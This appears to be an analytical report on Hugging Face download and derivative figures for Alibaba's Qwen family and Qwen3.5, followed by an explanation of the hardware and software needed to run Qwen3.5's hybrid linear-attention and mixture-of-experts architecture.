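Both totals are valid, but the larger one better reflects interest in the model, since a company that runs the 8-bit version is still running Qwen3.5. However, the grouping may make the scores look higher, because the project adds up several repositories for the model it is scoring, while the cutoffs seem to come from single repositories. At 90 days the cutoff for the largest class was about 1.1 million downloads, so the original-format repository alone would have scored at most about 3.5, which is still strong but lower than the published 5.85.

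The Hub's all-time total for the 35B-A3B is lower than the ATOM Project's count because it covers only the original repository, not the model's other official formats. The ATOM Project counted 12.7 million downloads at 60 days, in late April, while the Hub's total was 11.2 million on 8 June, six weeks later.

### Later counts

No complete series of download counts for the Qwen3.5 models seems to be public after May 2026, but a few separate figures suggest that downloads of the smaller models stayed high. The Hub's all-time total for the 4B was 19.7 million on 8 June, when the model was 98 days old. The ATOM Project counted 6.3 million at 60 days, which implies about 350,000 downloads a day in between, well over twice the rate of the previous month. Some of the difference may arise because the project filters outliers, and some of it disappeared a few days later, when the all-time total fell.

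The 9B, which has no published score, may have had even more download traffic than the 4B did later. In June 2026, abusyafii's *Models*, one user's collection on the Hub, listed it with 8.2 million downloads and about 1,580 likes. Download counts on such pages normally cover the last 30 days.

In September, Qwen's own page for the 4B model showed 7,282,672 downloads in the previous month. The model was half a year old by then, and Alibaba had released two newer generations, but it still drew more downloads in that month than the ATOM Project had counted in the model's first 60 days. Developers may have added the model to their tests or products in spring and left it there, so that automated systems kept downloading it. Growing interest among new users could also explain the increase.

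Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes two tools for following such figures: a dashboard with daily totals by organisation and region, and a catalogue of several hundred selected models with their adoption scores. In September 2026 the catalogue, *Artifacts Hub*, listed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a newer Qwen model with 125 billion parameters, with a score of 4.09 at 7 days. The Qwen3.5 model closest to it in size, the 122B-A10B, had scored 7.38. The newer model has a stricter licence, which may have put some people off. But the project updates its reference data every quarter, so the cutoff may have changed between the two scores.

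### How much Qwen3.5 added in February 2026

The ATOM Project counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026, and its researchers said the Qwen3.5 release may have inflated that figure. The release dates and early download counts allow an estimate of how large the direct effect could have been.

Only four of the eight models were available before the end of February. For three of them, the next published count after 28 February gives an upper limit on downloads by that date, because cumulative downloads should not fall over time. The 27B has no published count, so the estimate below assumes that it was downloaded as often as the 35B-A3B, the most downloaded of the models released on the same day.

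| Model | Time since release on 28 February | Count used as the limit | Most downloads by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 12 days | 14 days | 1.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 days | 7 days | 822,000 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 days | assumed equal to the 35B-A3B | 822,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4 days | 7 days | 165,000 |
| The four smaller models | not yet released | – | 0 |

The limits add up to about 3 million downloads, or 2% of Qwen's February total. If downloads arrived evenly between the published counts, the true figure was closer to 2 million. Both figures leave out the base versions, which have their own repositories, but doubling the limit to allow for them would raise the share to only 4%.

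Nearly all of the 153.6 million were requests for models that Qwen had released before Qwen3.5, so downloads of Qwen3.5 itself can't have inflated the month's total by much. The release may still have raised the total indirectly, if developers loaded older Qwen models to compare them with the new one, or if engine projects adding support for Qwen3.5 ran their existing Qwen tests more often. The published figures contain no evidence of either effect.

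Later totals don't make February look like an unusual peak either. Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, according to TNW. That averages about 270 million a month. This count should be higher than the ATOM Project's because it covers nearly every Qwen repository, including the embedding models that the ATOM Project leaves out. The two counts can't be compared month by month, but an average that high would be surprising if February had been a brief surge followed by a sharp fall.

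## How large is the Qwen family's following, and how much of it is due to Qwen3.5?

Qwen is by far the most downloaded and most adapted open-weight model family on the Hub, but most of those downloads and adaptations are of older models. The published figures suggest that Qwen3.5 accounted for between 2% and 21% of Qwen's Hub downloads in the first seven months of 2026, and for less than a quarter of the Qwen derivatives that existed by August.

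### Three totals and their dates

News reports about Qwen3.5 often give three totals for the whole Qwen family: more than 400 open models, more than one billion downloads and more than 200,000 derivatives. KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* had already reported the last two on 22 January 2026, attributing them to Hugging Face. Qwen3.5 came out 25 days later, so neither figure can include it.

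The growth in the number of Qwen models is harder to date. On 13 January, eHangzhou's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* repeated the Qwen team's figure of nearly 400. By mid-August the number was above 460, according to an emailed Alibaba statement that Rai (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The family passed 400 between those dates, possibly with the release of Qwen3.5. Alibaba seems to count each published variant as a model, since Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, find 66 models in the Qwen3 generation alone. Only about 60 or 70 of the 460 can have appeared after 13 January, and those include Qwen3.6 and other releases as well as Qwen3.5.

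Hugging Face published its own count in August, in *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), one day before the Bloomberg story. The table lists the main figures in order.

| Date in 2026 | Downloads | Derivatives | Source | What the downloads cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | 700 million | over 180,000 | Qwen team, via eHangzhou | The Hub, all time |
| 22 January | over 1 billion | over 200,000 | KrASIA, crediting Hugging Face | Not stated |
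| March | 942.1 million | – | Lambert and Brand | The Hub, selected language models, since November 2023 |
| 17 March | – | over 113,000, or over 200,000 on a looser count | Hugging Face | – |
| 14 August | 2,045 million | 151,448 | Hugging Face, via TNW | The Hub, 2026 only |
| 15 August | over 3 billion | over 300,000 | Alibaba, via Rai | Disputed |
| 30 November | – | over 170,000 | Hugging Face, via 凤凰网 | – |

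Qwen clearly leads, whichever figures are used. On the Hub, Google's models had 418 million downloads in the same part of 2026 and Meta's had 227 million, so Qwen had almost five times as many as Google and nine times as many as Meta.

### Why the download totals differ

The January figure of 700 million downloads and the March figure of 942.1 million probably come from the same series. eHangzhou reported that Qwen's downloads in December 2025 exceeded those of the next eight developers combined, and Lambert and Brand make the same comparison with the same eight developers. The totals are also consistent. Lambert and Brand's March figure covers downloads through the end of February, so subtracting February's 153.6 million leaves 788.5 million at the end of January. Qwen had 87.5 million downloads in December. If January's count was similar or somewhat higher, the total was close to 700 million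 around New Year.

The series is conservative because Lambert and Brand count only selected language models. For data through July 2025, they used monthly records from Hugging Face and removed abnormal spikes. From August 2025, they added unfiltered counts from their own daily snapshots.

Download totals can differ greatly depending on the data used. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that the Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters had more than 750 million downloads in 2025. A month later, the Qwen team reported a smaller total for all Qwen models since 2023. Filtering is the most likely reason for the discrepancy, but neither source gives enough detail to confirm this.

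KrASIA's figure of one billion downloads came nine days after the 700 million figure. Growth can't explain the difference, because it would mean 300 million downloads in nine days, more than three times the total for December. An unfiltered Hub count could plausibly have reached a billion by then, given what Praas and colleagues found, and so could a total that included ModelScope. In its two-sentence item, KrASIA doesn't specify which downloads it counted.

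Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads has caused more confusion. Rai wrote that the models had accumulated these downloads "in the past six months". eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) and *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article reprinted by China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, both describe the figure as cumulative and covering several platforms. The China Daily article names ModelScope as one of them. it-daily's *Dominance in open-source AI* repeats the six-month period and wrongly credits the figure to Hugging Face instead of Alibaba.

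The three billion downloads are much more likely to be a cumulative total than a six-month one. If the family had passed one billion in late January, it needed two billion more by mid-August, and Hugging Face alone recorded about that many in the period. According to eWeek, Hugging Face's count of 2,045 million covers January to July, which is about 290 million a month, or 1.75 billion in six months. For a six-month total of three billion, other platforms would have had to supply another 1.25 billion. Qwen's all-time total would then have been above 4 billion, and Alibaba would presumably have announced that larger number instead.

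Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads is 47% larger than the Hub's, not about a third larger, as TNW's article on the two figures says (the Hub's figure is about a third smaller than Alibaba's). But if Alibaba's total is cumulative, the two figures cover different periods, so the gap doesn't show that Alibaba exaggerated. The Hub's downloads from before 2026 would account for most of the difference.

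Adding the Hub's downloads from the first seven months of 2026 to even the conservative figure of 700 million gives more than 2.7 billion, before counting the first half of August. That would leave very little of the 3 billion for ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform in its largest market. Alibaba has published no breakdown, so either ModelScope's downloads are comparatively few or Alibaba counted them differently.

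TNW gives a second Hub figure, 2,061 million "including every repository". The extra 16 million is less than 1% of the total, so it doesn't change any of these comparisons.

### How Hugging Face and others count derivatives

When an uploader names a parent model, the Hugging Face Hub adds a tag of the form base_model:ORG/MODEL, and often a second tag for the type of relationship, such as "finetune" or "quantized". A list of new repositories on the Hub from 22 August 2026 includes a typical example, a 2-bit model called zunzuncito-maple-preview-2bit. It is tagged as a fine-tune of maple-preview-2bit-mlx, from the account deepgrove, and had no downloads at the time.

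The named parent may itself be a converted copy of another model. Judging by its name, this one is a conversion for Apple's MLX software. A model is counted as having no parent if its uploader leaves the line blank.

In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, and more than 200,000 models when it included "all models that tag Qwen". It didn't define the larger group, which presumably includes models that carry Qwen's name as a keyword without a formal link to a Qwen parent.

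January's figure of 200,000 may well come from the looser count. No source confirms this, but the dates fit. Hugging Face's stricter count grew from about 113,000 in its March report to 151,448 in its summer report. Constellation Research, quoting the summer report, puts the growth at roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day. At that rate the increase would take six to seven months, so the 113,000 probably dates from around January. That month, the stricter count would have been near 113,000 and the looser one near 200,000.

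Something like this must be true for January's claim to make sense, because it is higher than Hugging Face's own figures for August and even November. The January numbers are also hard to reconcile with one another. A rise from 180,000 to 200,000 in nine days would mean more than 2,000 new derivatives a day, but KrASIA reported a pace of about 200. The 180,000 figure was probably out of date when the Qwen team quoted it.

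Alibaba's figure of 300,000 derivatives is harder to explain. If the looser count grew in proportion to the stricter one, it would have reached about 268,000 by August. Derivatives on ModelScope could account for the difference.

Some of the gap may also come from derivatives built on other companies' copies of Qwen models. In the summer report, Unsloth was the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth, whose quantised versions of Qwen3.5 appeared within a day of the release, doesn't train large models from scratch. It can only rank this high if Hugging Face credits a derivative to the parent its uploader named, so that a fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model counts towards Unsloth's total and not Qwen's.

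This effect can't account for all of Alibaba's 300,000 derivatives. Google, in second place, had 82,506, and Meta had about 58,000, since Qwen had 2.6 times as many. Unsloth's count must lie between Google's and Meta's. Unsloth also repackages Llama and Google's Gemma models, but even if every model built on an Unsloth copy went back to Qwen, Qwen's total would be at most 234,000. At least 66,000 must therefore come from somewhere else, and Alibaba hasn't described how it counted.

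Lambert and Brand use a much narrower rule, counting a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its parent is on their list of tracked models. They also exclude GGUF and MLX versions, which repackage a model for personal computers without further training. The remaining derivatives are mostly fine-tunes and adapters, which are a better measure of how many developers build on a model.

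Five downloads is a low threshold, however. Qwen's share of new derivatives jumped in June 2024, and Lambert and Brand attribute most of the jump to spam that passed their filter. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the Hub's models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so a stricter threshold would shrink all the totals drastically. If Qwen's derivatives are typical, only about 22,000 of the 151,448 have at least 200 downloads.

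### Who makes them

Outsiders published nearly all of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models in Hugging Face's summer report, while Qwen itself published 54. GGUF conversions would make up almost a fifth of all 151,448 derivatives if the two counts cover the same repositories.

The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, puts downloads of Qwen models in GGUF format at about 39.6 million a month, nearly twice Gemma's and more than five times Llama's. Each downloaded file counts separately in this format, so the number of people is smaller, but the comparison between families should hold. These downloads are also some of the better evidence of individual use, since people mostly choose GGUF files to run models on their own machines.

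*Open Weights, Counted* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of the traffic to copies. An AI system wrote this audit, so it deserves some caution. It follows each model's parent links back to the original and credits the downloads to the original's developer. On this basis, Qwen had 51% of tracked language-model downloads in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. Copies in other accounts received 38% of Qwen's downloads, compared with 70% for the French company Mistral and 8% for OpenAI.

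The audit's figures are consistent with Hugging Face's summer report on at least one point. The audit gives Meta 40.8 million downloads and a 4.6% share, which implies about 890 million for all tracked models and 450 million for Qwen. Subtracting the 38% from other accounts leaves roughly 280 million for Qwen's own repositories, very close to the monthly average in the report. If the audit is right, a count limited to Qwen's own account misses more than a third of the downloads of Qwen-based models.

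The makers of Qwen derivatives range from hobbyists to Alibaba's competitors. DeepSeek built one of the smaller versions of its R1 reasoning model on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and this version had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. Chip makers publish versions for their own hardware. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the Hub's new repositories in September 2026, according to 凤凰网. The source has no separate figure for Qwen, but the number of derivatives is a weaker sign of human interest when a program can convert and upload a model on its own.

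For Qwen3.5 itself there is no published total. The closest thing is the model tree of the 0.8B, which listed 109 quantised versions. A few individual derivatives give an idea of the variety:

- Unsloth's Qwen3.5-9B-GGUF had about 706,000 downloads and 687 likes in Hugging Face's model listing in June 2026. The original 9B had 8.2 million downloads and about 1,580 likes in the same month, so the copy had less than a tenth of the downloads but more than 40% as many likes. Automated systems download models but don't like them, which may be why the two ratios differ so much.
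- The same listing includes Qwen3.5-9B-DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF, from a user called Jackrong. The name suggests that Jackrong fine-tuned the 9B on answers from DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a common way to pass on some of a larger model's habits to a small one.
- NVIDIA's 4-bit version of the 397B-A17B reduces the memory that the largest model needs on NVIDIA's chips.

Only the second is likely to be designed to answer questions differently from its parent, while the other two are smaller versions of the same model.

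### How much of the following belongs to Qwen3.5

The ATOM Report lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. Qwen's models hold 27 of the 70 places. Sorting them by generation gives this result:

| Generation | Places in the seven top tens | All-time downloads of those models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1 | 30 million |
| Qwen2.5 | 12 | 693 million |
| Qwen3 | 13 | 590 million |
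| Qwen3.5 | 1 | 4 million |

The only Qwen3.5 entry is the 397B-A17B, which ranks tenth among models above 250 billion parameters. The table puts Qwen3.5 at a disadvantage because the generation was three months old and several of its popular models fell just outside the lists. The 35B-A3B, for example, had 12.7 million downloads after 60 days, while tenth place in its class required 15.5 million. Even with all known Qwen3.5 downloads added, the generation would have only a few per cent of the total. Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, accounts for more than half of the downloads in the table.

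At most about 3 million of the 942.1 million downloads in the March report, or 0.3%, can have come from Qwen3.5's main repositories, because Qwen3.5 was less than two weeks old when that count ended.

Hugging Face's total of 2,045 million for January to July 2026 is the one Qwen3.5 is most likely to have affected. No source breaks it down by generation, but other published counts give a rough range for Qwen3.5's share.

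The low estimate is the sum of the latest counts available before August: 18.0 million for the 4B, 12.7 million for the 35B-A3B, 6.4 million for the 397B-A17B, 3.2 million for the 122B-A10B, and 8.2 million in a single month for the 9B. The sum is about 48 million, or 2.4% of the total. The true number must be considerably higher, because some of these counts end in April and three of the eight models are missing.

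The high estimate assumes that each of the eight models was downloaded about 350,000 times a day from its release until the end of July. The 4B was downloaded at that rate between early May and early June. This gives about 430 million downloads, or a 21% share. The rate is too high for the two largest models, which never came near it. It could be too low for the 0.8B and the 2B, since very small models sometimes attract enormous automated traffic and neither has a published count. A share near 10% seems more plausible than either end of the range.

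Qwen3.5's share of derivatives has a firmer upper limit. Developers added roughly 30,000 to 35,000 Qwen derivatives between 16 February and the end of July, going by Hugging Face's daily rate. If all of them were based on Qwen3.5, they would make up 20% to 23% of the August total. Many must have been based on older models or Qwen3.6, so the real share is lower.

KrASIA reported about 200 new Qwen-based models a day in January, before Qwen3.5, and Hugging Face found 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of the year. If the release had drawn in many new developers, the daily rate should have risen visibly. It seems more likely that Qwen3.5 gave existing Qwen users a newer model to work on, although it may also have prevented a decline.

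Qwen's share of new derivatives reached a high point around the time of the release. Lambert and Brand put it at 69% in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, while Meta's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Chinese models as a group had 70%, so nearly all new derivatives of Chinese models were built on Qwen. But little of the 69% can be due to Qwen3.5. Its first model was too large for most people to fine-tune, the next three came out only a few days before the end of February, and the four small ones, the easiest to adapt, weren't out yet.

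### Why Qwen leads

Hugging Face's summer report attributes Qwen's position to regular releases, models of many sizes, and the Apache 2.0 licence, according to The AI Wire. theCUBE Research gives almost the same explanation. Nobody has tested these reasons against each other, and they are hard to separate because Qwen had all three advantages at once. Comparisons with individual rivals help, because each rival lacks something different.

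Qwen's range of model sizes is a good explanation for its lead over other Chinese developers. Most downloads on the Hub are of small models, and several of these companies hardly make any small models. 华尔街见闻 reports that models above 70 billion parameters accounted for nearly all of MiniMax's downloads in 2026, 88% of Moonshot AI's and 55% of DeepSeek's. Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot, although Moonshot's large models are at least as prominent as Qwen's. In the ATOM Report, DeepSeek was well ahead of Qwen in models above 250 billion parameters, the class it concentrates on, with 47% of tracked downloads. Qwen had 44% of the downloads of models below 10 billion.

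Small models also cost less to fine-tune, which should help explain the number of Qwen derivatives. However, part of the download lead comes from automated tests, which tend to use small models whether or not anyone builds a product on them. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as all the models of six competing developers combined, but nobody knows how many of the Qwen3 downloads came from tests.

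Offering small models can't explain Qwen's lead over Meta and Google, because both publish small models too. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters are among the most downloaded in their size class, and a Gemma model with 1 billion is among the most downloaded in the class below.

The licence is a more likely explanation there, at least in comparison with Meta, whose Llama models come with Meta's own conditions. Hugging Face found that 59% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026 used Apache 2.0 and 22% used the similarly permissive MIT licence. Of the American models of that size, 29% used one of these two licences, 41% had custom terms and 30% stated no licence clearly. A company's lawyers can approve Apache 2.0 once and reuse the decision.

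But the same figures show that permissive licences are normal among Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have released very large models under the MIT licence, and neither has a following like Qwen's. Llama's history also fits this explanation poorly. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success in 2024 partly to its licence, which they describe as permissive, and the terms evidently didn't prevent Meta from leading the field.

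Meta released little after Llama 4 in April 2025, and its share of new derivatives kept falling. Qwen published Qwen3 that same month, updated it in the summer, and followed with Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 in 2026. On 4 December, it was uploading the first Qwen4 models. Regular releases matter because developers' engagement with an open model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to research cited in Hugging Face's spring report.

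Google also released Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 over the same period, and Mistral released many models, but Lambert and Brand found that both companies stagnated relative to Qwen. Downloads don't follow the newest release very closely, since Qwen2.5 still had the largest total in May 2026, twenty months after its launch. New models seem to keep developers from switching to another family more than they move existing systems to the latest version.

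The usual explanations for Qwen's popularity leave out quality. Chinese open models overtook American ones on two public comparisons in late 2024, and Lambert and Brand argue that even a small lead can greatly increase adoption because people tend to pick the best model available. This argument would apply to Qwen only if people pick the best model of a given size, since DeepSeek's large models drove much of the Chinese lead at the time.

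Qwen also benefits from already being ahead. Because many people use it, there are tutorials, tools and quantised versions that make it the easy choice for the next developer. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Qwen's influence as spread over many versions that developers reuse as components, and dates its lead in derivatives to mid-2025. At the start of 2026, weeks before Qwen3.5 came out, Interconnects wrote that "dethroning Qwen in adoption in 2026 looks impossible overall".

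## What must a chip and its software do to run Qwen3.5?

A chip can run Qwen3.5 if it has enough memory for the weights and software for each of the model's operations. Most of these operations were already common in early 2026. The main exception was the linear attention in three quarters of the layers, but Qwen had used it in another model five months earlier, so engineers had time to prepare.

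### From the model's files to the chip

The files on the Hub contain the model's parameters and settings, but no program to run it. Running it takes several layers of software, and a new model can fail at any of them.

The model code specifies the calculations and their order. The reference version is usually in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. Qwen's settings file for the 9B model gives the model type as "qwen3_5", and Transformers uses that name to find the right code. Software that doesn't recognize the name can't load the model. *Qwen3.5 Simulation Support Design Document* (yuyinkai, 2026) lists this failure for a tool that simulates Huawei's Ascend chips, although the tool already handled Qwen3.

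Inference engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp have their own versions of the model code, tuned for speed. They also group requests for processing and allocate memory to each one. The code for a new model can be fairly short. ChuanLi1101 (2026), in *[MODEL] Cherry-pick* proposed copying vLLM's Qwen3.5 support into a branch for AMD's chips, which added about 1,500 lines in 11 files. Much of the other code needed was already there, since vLLM builds its Qwen3.5 code on its code for Qwen3-VL, an earlier vision model.

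The engine passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that runs it on one type of chip. Developers often write kernels in Triton, a language with compilers for several makers' chips, but a Triton kernel that works on one chip may fail on another. In March 2026, wxsIcey (2026), in *[Model] Extract GatedDeltaNetAttention into shared layer for Qwen3Next and Qwen3.5*, explained that Intel's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors didn't support the way vLLM's linear attention arranged some data in memory, so its operations "must be rewritten" for both.

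Each chip maker provides a layer of software below the kernels: NVIDIA has CUDA, AMD has ROCm, Huawei has CANN, and the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads has MUSA. This layer compiles kernels into instructions for the chip and supplies routines for common jobs, such as multiplying matrices or moving data between chips. A kernel written directly in CUDA needs translating before it can run on another company's hardware.

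A chip has a fixed amount of memory and works quickly only in certain number formats. For example, according to SGLang's guide, NVIDIA's 4-bit version of the largest model requires an NVIDIA Blackwell chip.

A problem in one of these layers doesn't always cause an error message. While testing wxsIcey's change, another developer found that the 9B model ran on Intel hardware but had an accuracy problem. wxsIcey tried two prompts on an NVIDIA A100 and got normal output, so the other developer suspected a fault specific to Intel's platform.

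### The gated delta rule

In ordinary attention, the model stores a key and a value for every token it has read. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the content. For each new token, the model compares a query with all the stored keys and combines the values whose keys match best. As the text gets longer, the model has more keys and values to store and more work to do for each new token.

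Linear attention replaces this growing store with a matrix of fixed size. Qwen3.5 uses a form called Gated DeltaNet. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, define it by a rule that updates the matrix at every token:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

- Sₜ is the memory matrix after token number t, and Sₜ₋₁ is the same matrix one token earlier.
- kₜ and vₜ are the new token's key and value, each a column of numbers.
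- kₜᵀ is the key written as a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix, so vₜkₜᵀ has the same shape as the memory.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged.
- αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep.
- βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to write the new value.

The model calculates αₜ and βₜ from the text, so they change from token to token. It reads from the memory by multiplying the matrix by a query qₜ, which gives the output Sₜqₜ.

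The rule is easier to follow after multiplying out the brackets:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

First, the rule fades the whole memory by multiplying it by αₜ. The term αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ is the value the faded memory returns for the new key. The rule subtracts this old value from the new one and writes a fraction βₜ of the difference, or "delta", into the memory.

Suppose the memory holds the value 10 under a key of length 1, and a new token has the same key and the value 20. If αₜ = 1 and βₜ = 0.5, looking up the key afterwards returns 15. If αₜ stays at 1 and βₜ is also 1, the new value replaces the old one and the lookup returns 20. If αₜ is close to 0, the model erases nearly everything in the memory at once, which can be useful when the text changes subject.

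In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, each linear layer has 64 of these matrices, each 128 by 128. Besides the rule, the layer needs some smaller operations, including a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it. yuyinkai breaks the layer into seven operations, and a chip maker needs a working version of each.

### Why prompts and answers need different kernels

An engine has the whole prompt from the start, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the previous one. The formula is the same for the prompt and the answer, but the fastest way to calculate it is different.

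Applying the rule one token at a time to the longest prompt that Qwen3.5 accepts without adjustment would take 262,144 consecutive steps, each too small to keep a modern chip busy. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the text into chunks. Within a chunk, the correction for each token depends on what the earlier tokens wrote, and these dependencies form a triangular matrix. Inverting that matrix gives all the corrections at once. The remaining work is mostly matrix multiplication, which AI chips do efficiently, and only the memory matrix has to pass from one chunk to the next. Yang and colleagues developed this method for training, but it works equally well for reading prompts. With the 64-token chunks that yuyinkai describes, the longest prompt takes 4,096 steps.

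Engines write the answer with a second, "recurrent" kernel, which applies the rule directly to the stored matrix. The chunk kernel is poorly suited to this because it pads its input to a multiple of 64, so a single new token would need 63 empty positions added. The convolution also has two versions, one for whole prompts and one that updates a small store of recent tokens.

The two kernels need separate testing, because a mistake in the recurrent one may not show up until the model has written a long answer. Their memory needs also differ. In yuyinkai's analysis, the chunk kernel creates about 442 MB of temporary data, which an engine has to allow for when it divides up the chip's memory.

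### Why some layers keep full attention

If a text contains more separate facts than a fixed-size matrix can hold, the facts start to overlap and the model can't retrieve them exactly.

Yang and colleagues tested this by hiding a number in a long text and asking models with 1.3 billion parameters to find it. At about 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet found the number 92.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for Mamba2, which fades its memory but has no delta rule, and 18.6% for DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no fading. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's success rate fell to 29.6%. On more realistic retrieval tasks, it averaged 30.6%, compared with 37.0% for a model with ordinary attention and 39.0% and 40.1% for two hybrids.

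Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid. Qwen's card for the 397B-A17B lists 60 layers in 15 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer, or 45 linear and 15 full-attention layers in total. The 9B has the same pattern, with 24 linear and 8 full-attention layers. The tests by Yang and colleagues support mixing the two types, but not this particular ratio, since their models were much smaller and their hybrids applied attention to only the most recent 2,000 or so tokens.

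Because the model mixes full-attention and linear layers, the engine must manage two kinds of memory. Full-attention layers store a separate entry for each token, so if two requests begin with the same long document, the engine can reuse the entries up to the point where the requests differ. A linear layer combines all the earlier tokens into one matrix, so the engine can resume only from a point where it saved a copy of that matrix. As of December 2026, vLLM's recipe for the 397B-A17B still lists this kind of reuse as experimental. SGLang has a faster way to handle the saved copies, but it depends on kernels that work only on NVIDIA's GPUs.

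### Expert routing, images and multi-token prediction

Each layer of the 397B-A17B also contains 512 experts, which are small networks with their own parameters. For every token, a router picks 10 of them, and an eleventh, shared expert always runs. When an engine generates the next token for 64 users at once, the router makes 640 picks among the 512 experts. A good kernel groups the tokens by expert and processes each group together. When the experts are on different chips, the tokens also have to travel between them, so the speed of the connections matters.

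Engines and chip makers already had to solve these problems for earlier mixture-of-experts models. Five of the eight open Qwen3.5 models don't have routing. A vendor that has run only the 9B has dealt with the linear attention, but not with the experts or with splitting a very large model across many chips.

The vision encoder turns images and video frames into tokens that the language model can read. The 9B model's encoder has 27 layers, and each token covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, so a 1,920-by-1,088-pixel image becomes 2,040 tokens. The encoder needed relatively little new work because, according to the Transformers documentation, Qwen3.5 reuses the one from Qwen3-VL. An operator who doesn't need images can tell vLLM not to load the encoder, which frees some memory. Vendors can do the same in a demonstration, so a vendor's claim that its chip runs Qwen3.5 may cover only text.

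Multi-token prediction speeds up answers. A small extra part of the model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. The engine keeps the guesses before the first wrong one. According to vLLM's recipe, NVIDIA tested this on two of its B200 GPUs with three guesses per pass, and each pass produced 3.2 to 3.3 tokens on average.

Linear attention makes wrong guesses from multi-token prediction harder to undo. The engine can delete the entries for rejected tokens in a full-attention layer, but those tokens have already changed the matrix in a linear layer, so it must restore an earlier copy. Multi-token prediction is optional, and vendors sometimes add it later. vLLM's older *Qwen3.5 & Qwen3.6 Usage Guide* listed it as "under development" for AMD's GPUs, while the current recipe includes it.

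### How much memory the weights need

At 16 bits per parameter, 397 billion parameters take up 794 GB. Willison reported a slightly larger repository, at 807 GB. Together AI, a cloud company that sells access to the model, lists 403.4 billion parameters, which take up 807 GB at the same precision. The extra 6.4 billion are probably for multi-token prediction. If that part is one layer with its own 512 experts, as the published dimensions suggest, those experts alone have 6.4 billion parameters.

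Eight 80 GB cards have 640 GB between them, so they can't hold the 16-bit model. Eight 192 GB cards have 1,536 GB, which leaves plenty of room for users' conversations. At 8 bits per parameter, the model shrinks to 397 GB and fits on the eight 80 GB cards.

At 4 bits, the same sum gives 198.5 GB, but the real files are larger because developers don't shrink everything. vLLM's recipe lists 239 GB for AMD's 4-bit version, and SGLang's estimate is about 250 GB. In a script for a closely related version, AMD leaves the attention layers, vision encoder and multi-token prediction at higher precision. The main model's experts hold about 386.5 billion parameters, which take up 193 GB at 4 bits. AMD's format adds a scaling factor for every 32 values, about 12 GB in total, and the remaining 17 billion parameters need about 34 GB at 16 bits. Together these come to 239 GB.

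SGLang's guide lists how many GPUs to use for the largest model. A dash means the guide has no 4-bit setup for that chip.

| Chip | Memory per GPU | GPUs at 16 bits | GPUs at 8 bits | GPUs at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 8 | – |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 4 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 | 183 GB | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 275 GB | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 8 | 4 | – |
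| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 4 | 2 | – |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Fewer GPUs could sometimes work. Five B200s have 915 GB of memory, more than the 16-bit weights need, but engines usually split each layer evenly across the GPUs, and the model's 16 key heads (parallel sets of keys in each linear layer) can't be split evenly across five. They can't be split evenly across 32 either, and yuyinkai's simulator rejects that setting. vLLM's recipe also fits AMD's 4-bit version on a single MI355X, with 49 GB to spare.

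The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce any of these totals, because the next token may need different experts. The smaller models are much easier to fit. For the 35B-A3B, vLLM's recipe lists one H200 or two H100s at 16 bits, and a single 24 GB card at 4 bits.

### How much memory linear attention saves

Besides the weights, the engine stores the keys and values for each conversation. In a full-attention layer of the 397B-A17B, each token adds two keys and two values of 256 numbers each, which take up 2,048 bytes at two bytes per number. The table compares the real model with an imaginary version in which all 60 layers use full attention of this kind.

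| | Real model (15 full layers, 45 linear) | If all 60 layers were full |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values per token | 30,720 bytes | 122,880 bytes |
| Keys and values for 262,144 tokens | 8.05 GB | 32.21 GB |
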